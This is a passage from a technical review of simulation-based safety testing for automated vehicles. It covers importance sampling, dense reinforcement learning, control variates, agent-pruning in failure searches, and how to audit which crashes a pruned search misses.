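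The bound on the weights therefore grows with the length of the test. Feng and colleagues adjusted about 6.5 manoeuvres per mile for the first car, which is fewer than two in a typical 400-metre test. A 25-kilometre trip at the same rate would contain about 100, and the bound would be 2¹⁰⁰, or roughly 10³⁰. A bound that large gives no useful protection against extreme weights, although actual weights would usually be far smaller.

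In the 2026 version, the formula printed by Liu and colleagues does not match their text, which matters to anyone implementing the method. The formula multiplies the normalised criticality by 3,000 and leaves out the natural share, so its values do not add up to one. The text describes a weighted average like the one from 2021, which includes that share.

### Training on critical moments only

In 2021, a fixed formula set how often the selected vehicle did something dangerous. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained a neural network to set this frequency instead. Ordinary reinforcement learning works poorly for this task because very few moments in a drive affect whether a crash happens, and the useful information from them gets lost among the rest.

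Dense reinforcement learning discards uncritical states, in which none of the available manoeuvres would change the expected result. The program deletes these states from the training data and joins the remaining ones, so a crash at the end of a run directly affects what is learned from the last critical state, even if many uneventful steps came between them. Feng and colleagues prove that this leaves the training signal unchanged on average and never makes it noisier. If critical and uncritical states are equally noisy, as they roughly are early in training, the signal's variance is proportional to the share of states kept. In practice the program can't identify uncritical states exactly, so it uses the criticality score.

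One experiment isolates the effect of choosing which moments to learn from. A network controlled the eight vehicles nearest to the tested car, each with 33 possible manoeuvres every tenth of a second, and received a reward for causing a crash. A version that learned from every step made no progress, but a version that learned only from critical steps, with the other 99.3% discarded, learned to cause crashes. In one crash, a vehicle cut in ahead of the tested car while another changed lane and a third accelerated, boxing the car in.

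Eight vehicles with 33 manoeuvres each have 1.4 trillion joint choices per step, so the result is good evidence that a guided search can succeed even when the number of choices is very large. It is less clear how much computing the method saved, because the simulator still has to run the uneventful steps before the program can discard them. Feng and colleagues collected 60,000 steps of training data per round in all their experiments. If the dense version's 60,000 steps were all critical ones, each of its rounds needed about 140 times as much simulation as a round of the ordinary version.

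To estimate crash rates, they returned to perturbing one vehicle at a time. The criticality score still selects the vehicle and its dangerous manoeuvre, and the network sets only the probability of that manoeuvre. The network's reward favours estimates with low variance. A crash with a large weight is penalised heavily and a run without a crash is not penalised, so a network that learns from its own test runs can raise its reward by avoiding crashes that are hard to estimate. In their experiment, a network trained this way underestimated the crash rate. They solved the problem by collecting the training runs with a separate, fixed rule under which the vehicle makes the dangerous manoeuvre 1% of the time.

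On simulated motorways with two or three lanes, the trained network reached the usual precision with about 940 to 2,300 times fewer tests than random traffic. At a busy German roundabout, the factor was about 2,400. The gain was smallest for 25-kilometre trips, which took 1,800 tests instead of 1.7 million. A long trip is more likely to include a crash, so testing with random traffic takes fewer trips.

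The researchers also drove a real car running Autoware around two test tracks in Michigan, where it responded to virtual vehicles.

| Track | Tests in random traffic | Tests with the trained network | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway loop | 25 million | 156 | about 160,000 times |
| Urban track | 21 million | 117 | about 180,000 times |

The figures for random traffic must be calculations, because 25 million laps is too many to have driven for comparison. The savings reported for the track tests are not comparable with the simulation results, because the researchers used a simpler traffic model on the tracks. They chose it because the full model would still have required about 10,000 laps. The tests do show that the selection method can work with a physical car in real time.

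### Getting more from finished runs

The methods so far change which runs the simulator performs. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates*, instead adjust the results afterwards. A control variate is a quantity that tends to rise and fall with the result and has a known average. If h(x) is such a quantity and θ is its average, the program replaces each weighted result f(x) with

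f(x) − h(x) + θ

The average stays the same because h and θ cancel out, but the results vary less if h follows f closely. With a correlation of 0.9 and the best scaling of h, the variance falls by 81%, which cuts the number of runs needed to about a fifth.

Yang and colleagues build h from several simple driver models, each with its own way of disturbing traffic. The program chooses the best combination by regression on the finished tests, so it adapts to the tested car without new simulations. But when the models mix at every step, the number of possible combinations grows so fast that ten models and about 100 steps would give a regression with 10¹⁰² terms.

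The sparse version uses only the critical moments. It groups runs by how many of these they contain and fits a separate regression for each group. With three driver models, a run with two critical moments involves at most nine combinations. Fitting the regression to the same data it adjusts introduces a small bias, which the researchers consider negligible.

They tested this on an overtaking scene with two surrounding vehicles, one of which could cut in front of the tested car. The average number of tests needed was:

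| Method | Tests | Reduction from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Random traffic | 120 million | – |
| Disturbances at critical moments | 8.71 million | 13.8 times |
| The same, with sparse control variates | 1.29 million | 6.8 times |

Together the two steps reduced the number of tests by a factor of 93. The control variates helped more when the tested car differed from the models used to choose the disturbances, with an average gain of a factor of about 10 across cars with different settings. An earlier version, described in *Adaptive Testing for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2022), achieved a factor of about 30 in another overtaking test.

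Selecting moments gives a reduction of 13.8, far below the 500 and 6,000 of the 2021 study. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to their use of several driver models, which makes the method work for more kinds of cars but less efficiently for any one of them.

### Savings from agents and savings from moments

The adjustments in the 2021 study give a rough idea of how much the program narrowed the search by choosing when to intervene and which vehicle to disturb. The nearest eight vehicles made 381 manoeuvres per mile around the first car, which is about 48 seconds of driving if all eight were present. The program adjusted 6.5 of these manoeuvres, so it intervened in about one second out of seven and disturbed one of the eight vehicles each time. Together, the two choices limited the adjustments to about one manoeuvre in 59.

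The 500-fold and 6,000-fold reductions in tests combine the benefits of choosing a vehicle, a moment and a manoeuvre, because they were measured against traffic in which no vehicle was disturbed. The overtaking study found a 13.8-fold reduction with no choice of vehicle, since only one car could cut in. The eight-vehicle experiment from 2023 kept the vehicles the same and changed only the moments used for training, and this change determined whether learning succeeded.

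None of these studies isolated the saving from choosing agents, which would require keeping the moments the same and varying the number of vehicles disturbed. A developer could run the 2021 method with the highest-scoring vehicle, then with a random nearby vehicle, then with all eight, intervening at the same kinds of moments each time. The large savings these studies report are good evidence for concentrating on critical moments, but they don't show how much of the gain would remain if the search disturbed every nearby vehicle.

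### Reporting a saving fairly

A fair comparison gives the pruned and unpruned searches the same total computing time and counts everything the pruned search needs, including scoring, training and any runs used to tune the selector. Processor time is a better measure than the number of runs, because a pruned run may take longer. If the developer will reuse a trained selector on many versions of a system, the training time can be divided among them, as long as the number of versions is reported. Repeating both searches with different random seeds would show how much the measured saving varies by chance.

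The natural baseline for a failure search that prunes agents is the same guided search with every agent available. Beating random traffic is weak evidence that pruning helps, because an unpruned guided search would beat it too. Random traffic is the right baseline for estimating a crash rate, since the developer would otherwise use it.

The report should also include recall, because a search can be fast by skipping difficult failures. Suppose a pruned search finds 40 crashes of three kinds in 100 hours, while the full search finds 15 crashes of five kinds in the same time. The pruned search finds crashes 2.7 times as fast but misses at least two kinds of failure. A developer repairing the system may prefer the slower search, since many versions of the same crash can have a single cause.

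In 2023, Feng and colleagues compared the types and severity of crashes as well as their overall rate, which most studies had not done, and found that the weighted results agreed with random traffic within the margin of error. But their 234 million random tests would have contained only about 37 crashes. A type that made up 2% of all crashes would have had a 47% chance of not appearing among them, so the comparison could easily have missed a rare kind of failure that the selection made harder to find.

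## Failures that pruning hides, and how to detect them

A pruned search cannot find a failure if every way of causing it requires perturbing an agent the search has dropped. This can happen when the agent affects the system through other traffic, the failure requires perturbing several agents at once, the agent becomes important only after the selection, or the system reacts to an agent that should be irrelevant. The pruned search's results don't reveal these missed failures, so a developer has to look for them separately.

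### A distant agent that acts through others

Lorry B can cause a crash in the motorway scene without coming near the system under test. Suppose B makes an emergency stop at 8 m/s², and A's driver, who is looking away, starts to brake 2.6 seconds later. A then also has to brake at 8 m/s², and stops about two metres short of the lorry. In the earlier calculation, a system that took a second to react and braked at 6 m/s² hit A 2.7 seconds after A began braking this hard. If the system responds only to the car directly ahead, the crash therefore comes 5.3 seconds after B began to brake. If B had carried on at 10 m/s, A's driver could have reacted just as late and needed to brake at only 1.8 m/s², and the system could have slowed down in time.

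Whether B is kept depends on the measure used to select vehicles. Time-to-collision ranks the lorry first. Choosing the three nearest vehicles keeps A, C and D but drops B. A reachability test with a three-second horizon selects the same three, but it guarantees only that B cannot hit the system itself. Without B, the search can still find the collision by making A brake, but its estimate of the collision's likelihood will be wrong, and engineers will be shown the wrong situation.

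*Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer* (2023) calls agents like B indirect causal agents, meaning that they strongly influence the tested agent's path but never directly. In its example from a simulated crowd, an elderly pedestrian affects the tested agent only by changing another pedestrian's path. The researchers identified such agents by removing one pedestrian at a time and rerunning the simulation. This can detect a chain of influence of any length, because everyone else reacts to the removal, but it misses an agent if another agent would have had the same effect in its absence.

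*Agent-Specific Effects* (2023) measures how much of an action's effect on the outcome passes through a chosen group of other agents. In its experiments, the other agents' behaviour often accounted for a large part of the effect. The method applies to multi-agent decision problems in general, so the result doesn't show how common it is in traffic for effects to pass through other agents. Human labels are a poor way to find out, since Roelofs and colleagues did not expect their labellers to trace such indirect effects.

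To add the agents that influence the selected ones, a developer needs to know which agents react to which. The developer can find out by disturbing each of the twenty agents once, in a separate run, and recording whose paths change. Including an undisturbed run for comparison, this takes 21 runs, or about 16 minutes at 47 seconds each, and covers all 380 possible links from one agent to another. A is on the list and its path changes when B brakes, so B is added too.

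The map shows only the effects of the disturbance the developer tried. B's braking might affect A even if B changing lanes does not. To keep the list short, the developer could add only the vehicle directly ahead of each selected agent, which at most doubles the list's length. This recovers B, but not a car in front of B whose braking makes the lorry stop.

### Failures that need several agents

*ROCAS* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2024), a study of how to trace the causes of driving-system accidents, includes 144 cases. In three of them, Baidu's driving system, Apollo, stopped behind a pair of stationary vehicles even though there was enough room to pass between them. Presumably neither vehicle would have blocked it alone. The three-aircraft conflict in the early tests of ACAS X also had no counterpart with two aircraft, and the crash involving A and C requires both cars.

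Pruning is more likely to lose a failure that needs several agents, because the search can find it only if pruning keeps all of them. If a measure keeps each needed agent independently with probability r, a failure that needs k agents stays findable with probability rᵏ. If a search instead picks five of twenty agents at random, it includes a given pair about 5.3% of the time and a given triple about 0.9% of the time.

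| Agents the failure needs | Each kept with probability 0.9 | Five of twenty at random | Ten of twenty at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 25% | 50% |
| 2 | 81% | 5.3% | 24% |
| 3 | 73% | 0.9% | 11% |
| 4 | 66% | 0.1% | 4.3% |

To keep 95% of three-agent failures, a measure would have to keep each needed agent 98.3% of the time.

The misses may not be independent. If a measure misses each of three agents 10% of the time, it keeps all three in 90% of cases when the misses always coincide, and in 70% when no two ever do. Independence gives 73%, near the bottom of that range. The 0.9 chance of keeping each agent is a more serious uncertainty, because agents that matter only in combination are harder to recognise. In Lusvarghi and Gozalvez's test of attention, the share of relevant objects found fell from at least 85% in scenes with one to under 50% in scenes with two.

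A single recall figure can hide this weakness. Suppose 70% of failures need one agent, 20% need two and 10% need three. With r at 0.9, overall recall is 86%, but recall for the three-agent failures is only 73%. A developer should therefore report recall separately for each size of smallest failure set. Recall is higher when different sets of agents can cause the same failure. If either of two triples with no agents in common is enough, the chance of keeping at least one complete triple rises to 93%.

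Scoring groups of agents would solve the problem directly, but there are too many groups to try. Testing every pair takes about 90 hours, as calculated earlier. Twenty agents form 1,140 triples, and testing every combination of six disturbances per agent in each triple takes 246,240 runs, or 134 days.

A greedy search needs fewer runs, and it can find some pairs if it measures near misses as well as crashes. It keeps the single disturbance that brings the system closest to a crash, then tries adding each disturbance of each other agent. If hard braking by A gives the nearest miss, the second step combines it with six disturbances for each of the other 19 agents, which takes 114 runs, or an hour and a half. This would find the crash involving C if C's drift is among the six and comes at the right moment. The search still misses pairs in which neither disturbance alone brings the system any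 closer to a crash.

*Evaluation as Evolution* chooses a whole set of agents from the structure of their interactions, then filters out infeasible choices. Random sets of the same size produced a failure rate of 28.57%, substantially lower than that of the chosen sets. Using the structure without the filter also stressed the tested system more than random choice did, but produced less valid scenes. This is evidence that choosing agents as a group can produce more failures. It doesn't show which failures the chosen sets missed, because a high failure rate can come from many versions of the same crash.

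A strong adversary can also make the other agents look unimportant. *ScenePilot* (2026) added 30 and then 50 ordinary vehicles to a left turn across traffic in which one optimised vehicle was already causing collisions. On average, the collision rate rose only from 0.89 to 0.91. The rate was already too high to rise much, and the search did not perturb any of the added vehicles, so the result is weak evidence of what they could have done together.

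### Agents that become important later

Suppose one of the sixteen distant vehicles in the motorway scene is a car 160 metres behind the system, travelling at 33 m/s in the middle lane. It gains eight metres every second and draws level after 20 seconds, when it could block the escape route just as C does at the start. A search that picks the few vehicles nearest the system at the start of the run never disturbs this car.

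In *CounterScene*, Jing, Hao and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier scenario generators for selecting agents only once. A search that rescores all vehicles within 50 metres every second can start perturbing the approaching car after 14 seconds, six seconds before the car draws level. This is enough time for a swerve, but the search still cannot find a failure that depends on the car speeding up in the first ten seconds.

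*Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) rescores the agents at every control step. A classifier made of decision trees estimates how suitable each agent is as the adversary, using 13 features such as distance, closing rate, bearing and time-to-collision. To avoid rapid switching between agents, the program changes the adversary only when the same new candidate has scored highest for several steps in a row.

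This waiting period delays the response to a new danger. If each step lasted 0.1 seconds and the program required five steps of agreement, it would switch half a second late, which is nearly a fifth of the time between A's braking and the crash. The features also describe each agent's position and motion only relative to the tested car, so they don't directly record whether an agent is blocking the car's escape from another vehicle. The program has only one active adversary at a time, so it can disturb A and then C, but not both at once.

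A developer can avoid interrupting a manoeuvre halfway by adding new agents to the selection without removing old ones, but the search then grows during the run.

### Agents that should not matter

Some failures happen because the system under test reacts to something harmless. In five of the cases that Feng, Ye and colleagues studied, a research driving system called LAV stopped abruptly in a roundabout because a red truck ahead looked partly like a red traffic light. LAV's neural network estimated the probability that it should brake at only about 0.2, but the software braked at anything above 0.1. When the researchers removed the truck from the simulated scene, LAV drove on. They also cite a real case in which Tesla's driver-assistance software braked for a stop sign printed on a roadside billboard.

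Abrupt stops like these could cause a rear-end collision. A criticality measure based on position and speed has no information about colour, so it would rate a red truck the same as a white one. It might still select the truck for being close, but position and speed would give no grounds for selecting a similar truck far from the car's path that caused the same mistake.

In *Causal Agents*, Roelofs and colleagues tested how much path-prediction networks depend on seemingly irrelevant agents by deleting every agent that no labeller had marked as relevant. If the labels were correct, the car's recorded path was still the right answer after the deletion. They ran several versions of three networks on the original and reduced scenes. Each network predicts six possible paths for the car, and its error is the average distance between the recorded path and the closest prediction.

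A network that ignored irrelevant agents would have made the same predictions in both scenes. Instead, the error changed by between 0.07 and 0.23 metres on average, the 25–38% mentioned earlier. The change was small in most scenes, but it exceeded a metre in some and reached as much as eight metres in a few. Deleting the unmarked agents often reduced the error, in 43% of scenes for one network, so the researchers averaged the absolute changes.

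The table gives the average change over all the networks.

| Agents deleted | Average change in error |
|---|---|
| All agents that labellers marked | 0.145 m |
| All agents that nobody marked | 0.131 m |
| As many unmarked agents as there were marked ones | 0.051 m |

Deleting all the unmarked agents had almost as much effect as deleting all the marked ones, mainly because there were far more of them. When equal numbers were deleted, the unmarked agents had about a third of the effect of the marked ones. This matters for pruning because many agents with little individual influence can have a considerable effect together.

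The experiment has two weaknesses as evidence of irrational behaviour. The labels are uncertain, since 24% of the marked agents were marked by only one of the five labellers, and a sixth person might well have marked others. The reduced scenes were also unusually empty, so the networks may have done badly because they had seen few similar scenes in training. But in some scenes the predicted path broke the rules of the road layout after the unmarked agents were removed. Roelofs and colleagues suggest that the networks were using other vehicles to infer where the road was, even though the networks had a detailed map.

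Later studies confirm the effect but differ on its size. Jost and colleagues used the same labels to test two other networks, MTR and EDA. Deleting the unmarked agents changed the error by 12.7% and 17.0%, compared with 61.7% and 72.7% for the marked ones. These networks distinguished the two groups much better than the earlier ones did, but Jost and colleagues trained them on only a fifth of the data, so the studies are not directly comparable.

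*SPARTAN* (2024) compared an ordinary attention network with one trained to use as few links between agents as possible. The sparse network was much less sensitive to deletions. Limiting attention to the nearest agents also helped, but less. *Curb Your Attention* (2024) reports that accurate prediction networks often rely heavily on agents with no causal influence, and proposes blocking attention to them. The problem therefore extends beyond the networks in the original experiment, but its size depends on each network's design and training.

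All four of these studies tested prediction, and a changed prediction may not change how a car drives. Guo and colleagues tested a planner, SparseDrive, on 81 recorded moments from nuScenes. They removed each detected agent inside the planner and measured how far the planned path moved. On average, removing an agent that could physically affect the car moved the path 9.5 times as much as removing one that could not. At some moments, however, removing the most influential of the physically irrelevant agents moved the path as much as removing a relevant one. Pruning with a physics-based measure would drop these influential agents, even though the measure is right on average.

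Their classification is not ideal for failure search because it treats agents beside or behind the car as unable to affect the immediate plan. On the motorway, it would probably count both C and D as irrelevant. Some of the reactions they call spurious may therefore have been sensible caution.

The researchers also built an artificial planner with a deliberate flaw that made it brake whenever it detected a roadside mailbox. On a scale from 0 to 1, mailboxes had an average influence of 0.84 on this planner, compared with 0.76 for vehicles in its path or cutting in. The mailboxes' average physical relevance was only 0.06, compared with 0.78 for the vehicles. In one scene, three irrelevant roadside objects made the planner cover 23.0 metres instead of 35.9. The experiment shows how a physical measure can miss such a failure, but because the flaw was deliberate, it doesn't show how common the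 failure is.

Guo and colleagues flag an object if it has a large influence on the plan but little physical relevance. In the artificial scenes, 95% of the flagged objects were spurious, and the method found 89% of all spurious objects. They hide the flagged objects from the planner to improve its driving. A failure search could instead perturb the flagged agents to look for failures. The developer would still need to measure each agent's influence, either inside the planner or by removing agents and rerunning the planner.

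### Reserving runs for random agents

Runs with randomly chosen agents help to train a selector, and they can also find failures that the developer could not have foreseen. Larger random groups cover more combinations per run. In the earlier example, 100 runs with random pairs had a 41% chance of including A and C together. With five random agents in each run, that chance rises to 99.6%, and the chance of including a given triple is 59%. Raising the chance for the triple to 95% takes about 340 runs.

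The search must also choose the right disturbances. Suppose one in 50 runs that perturb the right agents produces the failure. The chance of finding a given two-agent failure in the 100 runs then falls to 10%, and the chance for a three-agent failure to 1.7%. A guided search would do better if it could return to the same group several times, but it would then try fewer groups. Larger groups contain more of the needed combinations, but they also add unnecessary disturbances that make each failure look less likely. The developer can afterwards reduce the failure to the disturbances it needs.

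Jing and colleagues' results suggest that random runs need not waste much effort. They tested different rules for choosing one adversary on 100 scenes from nuScenes, keeping the scenario generator the same. Their own rule estimates how much danger each vehicle is preventing by behaving as it does, for instance by reaching a crossing point after the tested car has left. The table gives the share of scenes in which the adversary hit the tested car and how far the generated paths strayed from the recorded ones, both averaged over runs of three and seven seconds.

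| How the adversary was chosen | Collisions | Distance from recorded paths |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest time-to-collision | 8.0% | 1.04 m |
| Nearest | 9.5% | 1.00 m |
| Random | 10.0% | 1.02 m |
| Jing and colleagues' rule | 11.0% | 0.72 m |

The collision rates of the best and worst rules differ by about three scenes in 100, which is not firm evidence that any rule is better than chance. The paths differ more. Jing and colleagues argue that when the generator controls the wrong vehicle, it has to force unnatural behaviour to produce a collision. If so, failures from random runs would be less plausible on average, but still useful for finding which agents the measure overlooks.

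The collision rate counts only crashes between the tested car and the chosen adversary. If the adversary made a second vehicle hit the tested car, the experiment would not count that crash. The comparison therefore cannot reveal failures that the adversary causes indirectly through other traffic. It also does not measure failures that need two adversaries.

### Auditing a measure with a control search

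To find out what a measure misses, a developer needs failures that the measure played no part in finding. The audit has three steps:

1. Run a control search that can disturb every agent.
2. Reduce each failure it finds to a smallest failure set.
3. Calculate the measure's scores in the same scenes and check whether it would have selected every member of each set.

The measure's recall is the share of failures that pass the third step. If the pruned search reselects agents during a run, the check must also confirm that each agent is on the list when its disturbance is needed.

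The second step is necessary because a control search usually disturbs agents that contribute nothing to the failure. If a crash involved A and C but the search also made twelve distant cars change speed, then without this step the developer would conclude that a good measure should have kept all fourteen. Delta debugging can remove the unnecessary disturbances automatically. *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* (Zeller and Hildebrandt, 2002) describes the general method and recommends applying it whenever an automated test fails. *Simplifying Failure-Inducing Input* (Hildebrandt and Zeller, 2000) reports an early demonstration in which the method reduced 95 user actions that crashed the Mozilla web browser to three, and 896 lines of a web page to the single line responsible.

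With traffic, each test replays the failed run with some agents returned to their nominal behaviour. Suppose the search disturbed eight agents, numbered 1 to 8, and the crash needs agents 2 and 7. Following the algorithm that Cleve and Zeller set out, the program would proceed like this:

- It disturbs only agents 1–4, then only 5–8. Neither run crashes, so it divides the agents into four pairs.
- No pair causes the crash alone. The program then leaves out one pair at a time and finds that the crash still happens without 3 and 4.
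- It finds that 5 and 6 are also unnecessary, which leaves 1, 2, 7 and 8.
- It divides these into single agents and finds that it can leave out 1 and 8, but neither 2 nor 7.

This takes 16 different runs. Leaving out one agent at a time would take eight, plus two to confirm the final pair, so the simpler method is better here. Delta debugging is faster when it can discard large parts of the input at once. If one agent out of twenty caused the crash, delta debugging would need at most ten runs.

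Agents that the program leaves out should stay in the scene, as they would in a pruned search, because deleting them could itself change the outcome.

Replaying recorded disturbances can also make the set look larger than necessary. For example, A might have been able to cause a crash alone by braking slightly earlier, even though its recorded braking caused one only because C was drifting. The audit would then count dropping C as an error in the measure, although the pruned search could have found a crash without C. To check, the developer can run the pruned search on each scene where the measure seems to have missed a failure. If the search finds the same kind of failure, the measure has not hidden it.

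Simulators that give different results on identical runs make the reduction less reliable. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* cites an earlier study of driving simulators in which up to 74% of tests were flaky in some configurations. If a set of agents causes a crash in only 70% of replays, a single replay would wrongly rule it out 30% of the time. Five replays would all miss the crash only 0.24% of the time, but repeating each of twenty tests five times takes 100 runs, or 1.3 hours per failure.

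The same study reduces this work by trying removals quickly and repeating runs only to confirm a result. In its tests on a lift-control system and a mobile robot, the shortened tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals, probably because they contained fewer unrelated events that could vary. The same may be true of traffic, where each unnecessary disturbance can alter the timing of the crash.

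### How an audit can flatter a measure

An audit can produce a perfect score automatically if it chooses what to check using the same measure as the pruning. Guo and colleagues demonstrated this with a filter that uses a physical score to hide every irrelevant object from a planner. They first tested stability by removing the objects that were irrelevant by that same score. The filter had already hidden those objects, so the plan could not change, and stability was exactly 1.00 for every planner. When they inserted a new irrelevant object instead, stability was 0.993.

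The difference was small in that case, but the same mistake could be serious in a failure search. A control search that starts with the agents nearest the system would make a distance score's recall look excellent, much like the feedback loop in training a selector. The reduction step can introduce a similar bias. The program that Feng, Ye and colleagues use to identify the object that triggered an accident favours objects close to the car and in front of it. This is reasonable for explaining an accident quickly, but it would bias an audit in favour of a distance score.

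Even an unbiased control search finds the easiest failures first, and those tend to need few agents. Recall among the failures it finds is therefore probably higher than recall among all failures. Running two control searches with different kinds of guidance gives a rough estimate of how many kinds of failure both missed. If one finds 20 kinds, the other finds 15, and 10 appear in both, the estimated total is 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30 kinds, of which the two searches have found 25. This assumes that the searches are independent, and if both tend to miss the same difficult failures, the true total is higher.

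Small samples add uncertainty. If a measure would have kept 36 of 40 failures, its recall in the sample is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 76% to 97%. If it would have kept all of 30 failures, its true recall could still be as low as about 90%. These figures assume the failures are independent, so forty versions of the same crash provide much less information than forty different ones.

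The developer should also decide whether to count failures equally or weight them by probability. Suppose a measure keeps nine of ten kinds of failure, but the tenth accounts for 60% of the total probability of failure. The measure's recall is then 90% by count and 40% by probability. Recall by count suits a developer looking for faults to repair, while recall by probability shows how much of the risk the search can still find.

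### What zero missed failures can prove

Natural runs, in which every agent varies as it would in ordinary traffic, avoid the bias of a guided control search. A missed failure is then a run that ends in failure because of disturbances by agents that the measure would have dropped. If missed failures happen with probability p per run, the chance of seeing none in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. For 3,000 runs,

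(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

A developer who sees no missed failures in 3,000 runs can conclude with 95% confidence that such failures happen in at most about 0.1% of runs. For n runs, the bound is about 3 ÷ n.

This check is unlikely to detect rarer failures. A missed failure with a probability of one in a million has a 0.3% chance of appearing in 3,000 runs. The crash that needs both A and C, which had a probability of one in 10 million in the earlier example, has a 0.03% chance. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million runs. At 47 seconds each, 3,000 runs take 39 hours on one machine, and three million take four and a half years.

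The bound also gives no information about recall if the runs contain no failures. Suppose the system fails once in a million runs. A measure that dropped every agent would almost certainly miss no failures in 3,000 runs, just as a perfect measure would. The developer therefore needs to report how many failures the natural runs produced and how many the measure would have missed.

The result applies only to the traffic model and mix of scenes used in the runs. Three thousand variations of one motorway scene give no information about junctions. Importance sampling can test rarer failures with fewer runs, and its estimates stay unbiased if every failure that natural traffic could produce remains possible. In an audit, the method of choosing disturbances should not depend on the measure being tested, because the failures that the measure overlooks would then be the ones the method produces least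 often.

### Whether published studies report such audits

No published study appears to report the complete audit, which involves running an unpruned control search, reducing each failure and checking the measure against the resulting sets. Driving researchers rarely use the reduction step even for its original purpose of explaining known failures. Shaw and colleagues reviewed research on debugging driving systems from January 2015 to February 2025 and found 15 studies that met their criteria. Only two of these reduce a failed scene to the vehicles or other objects responsible, and both do so to help engineers find faults.

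Published checks of selection methods usually cover one part of the audit. Jing and colleagues compared collision rates under different selection rules, and *Evaluation as Evolution* compared its chosen agents with random ones. Neither comparison shows which failures disappeared. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez measured the share of relevant objects that attention missed, but they defined relevance by removing one object at a time from a single moment, so their figures do not cover crashes that develop over several seconds.

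Roelofs and colleagues suggest using their human labels to check automatic scores of agent importance. This would take much less work than a control search, because the labels already exist for thousands of recorded scenes. But the labels describe how agents affected the car during normal drives, so a score could pass the check and pruning based on it could still remove an agent that would be dangerous if perturbed.
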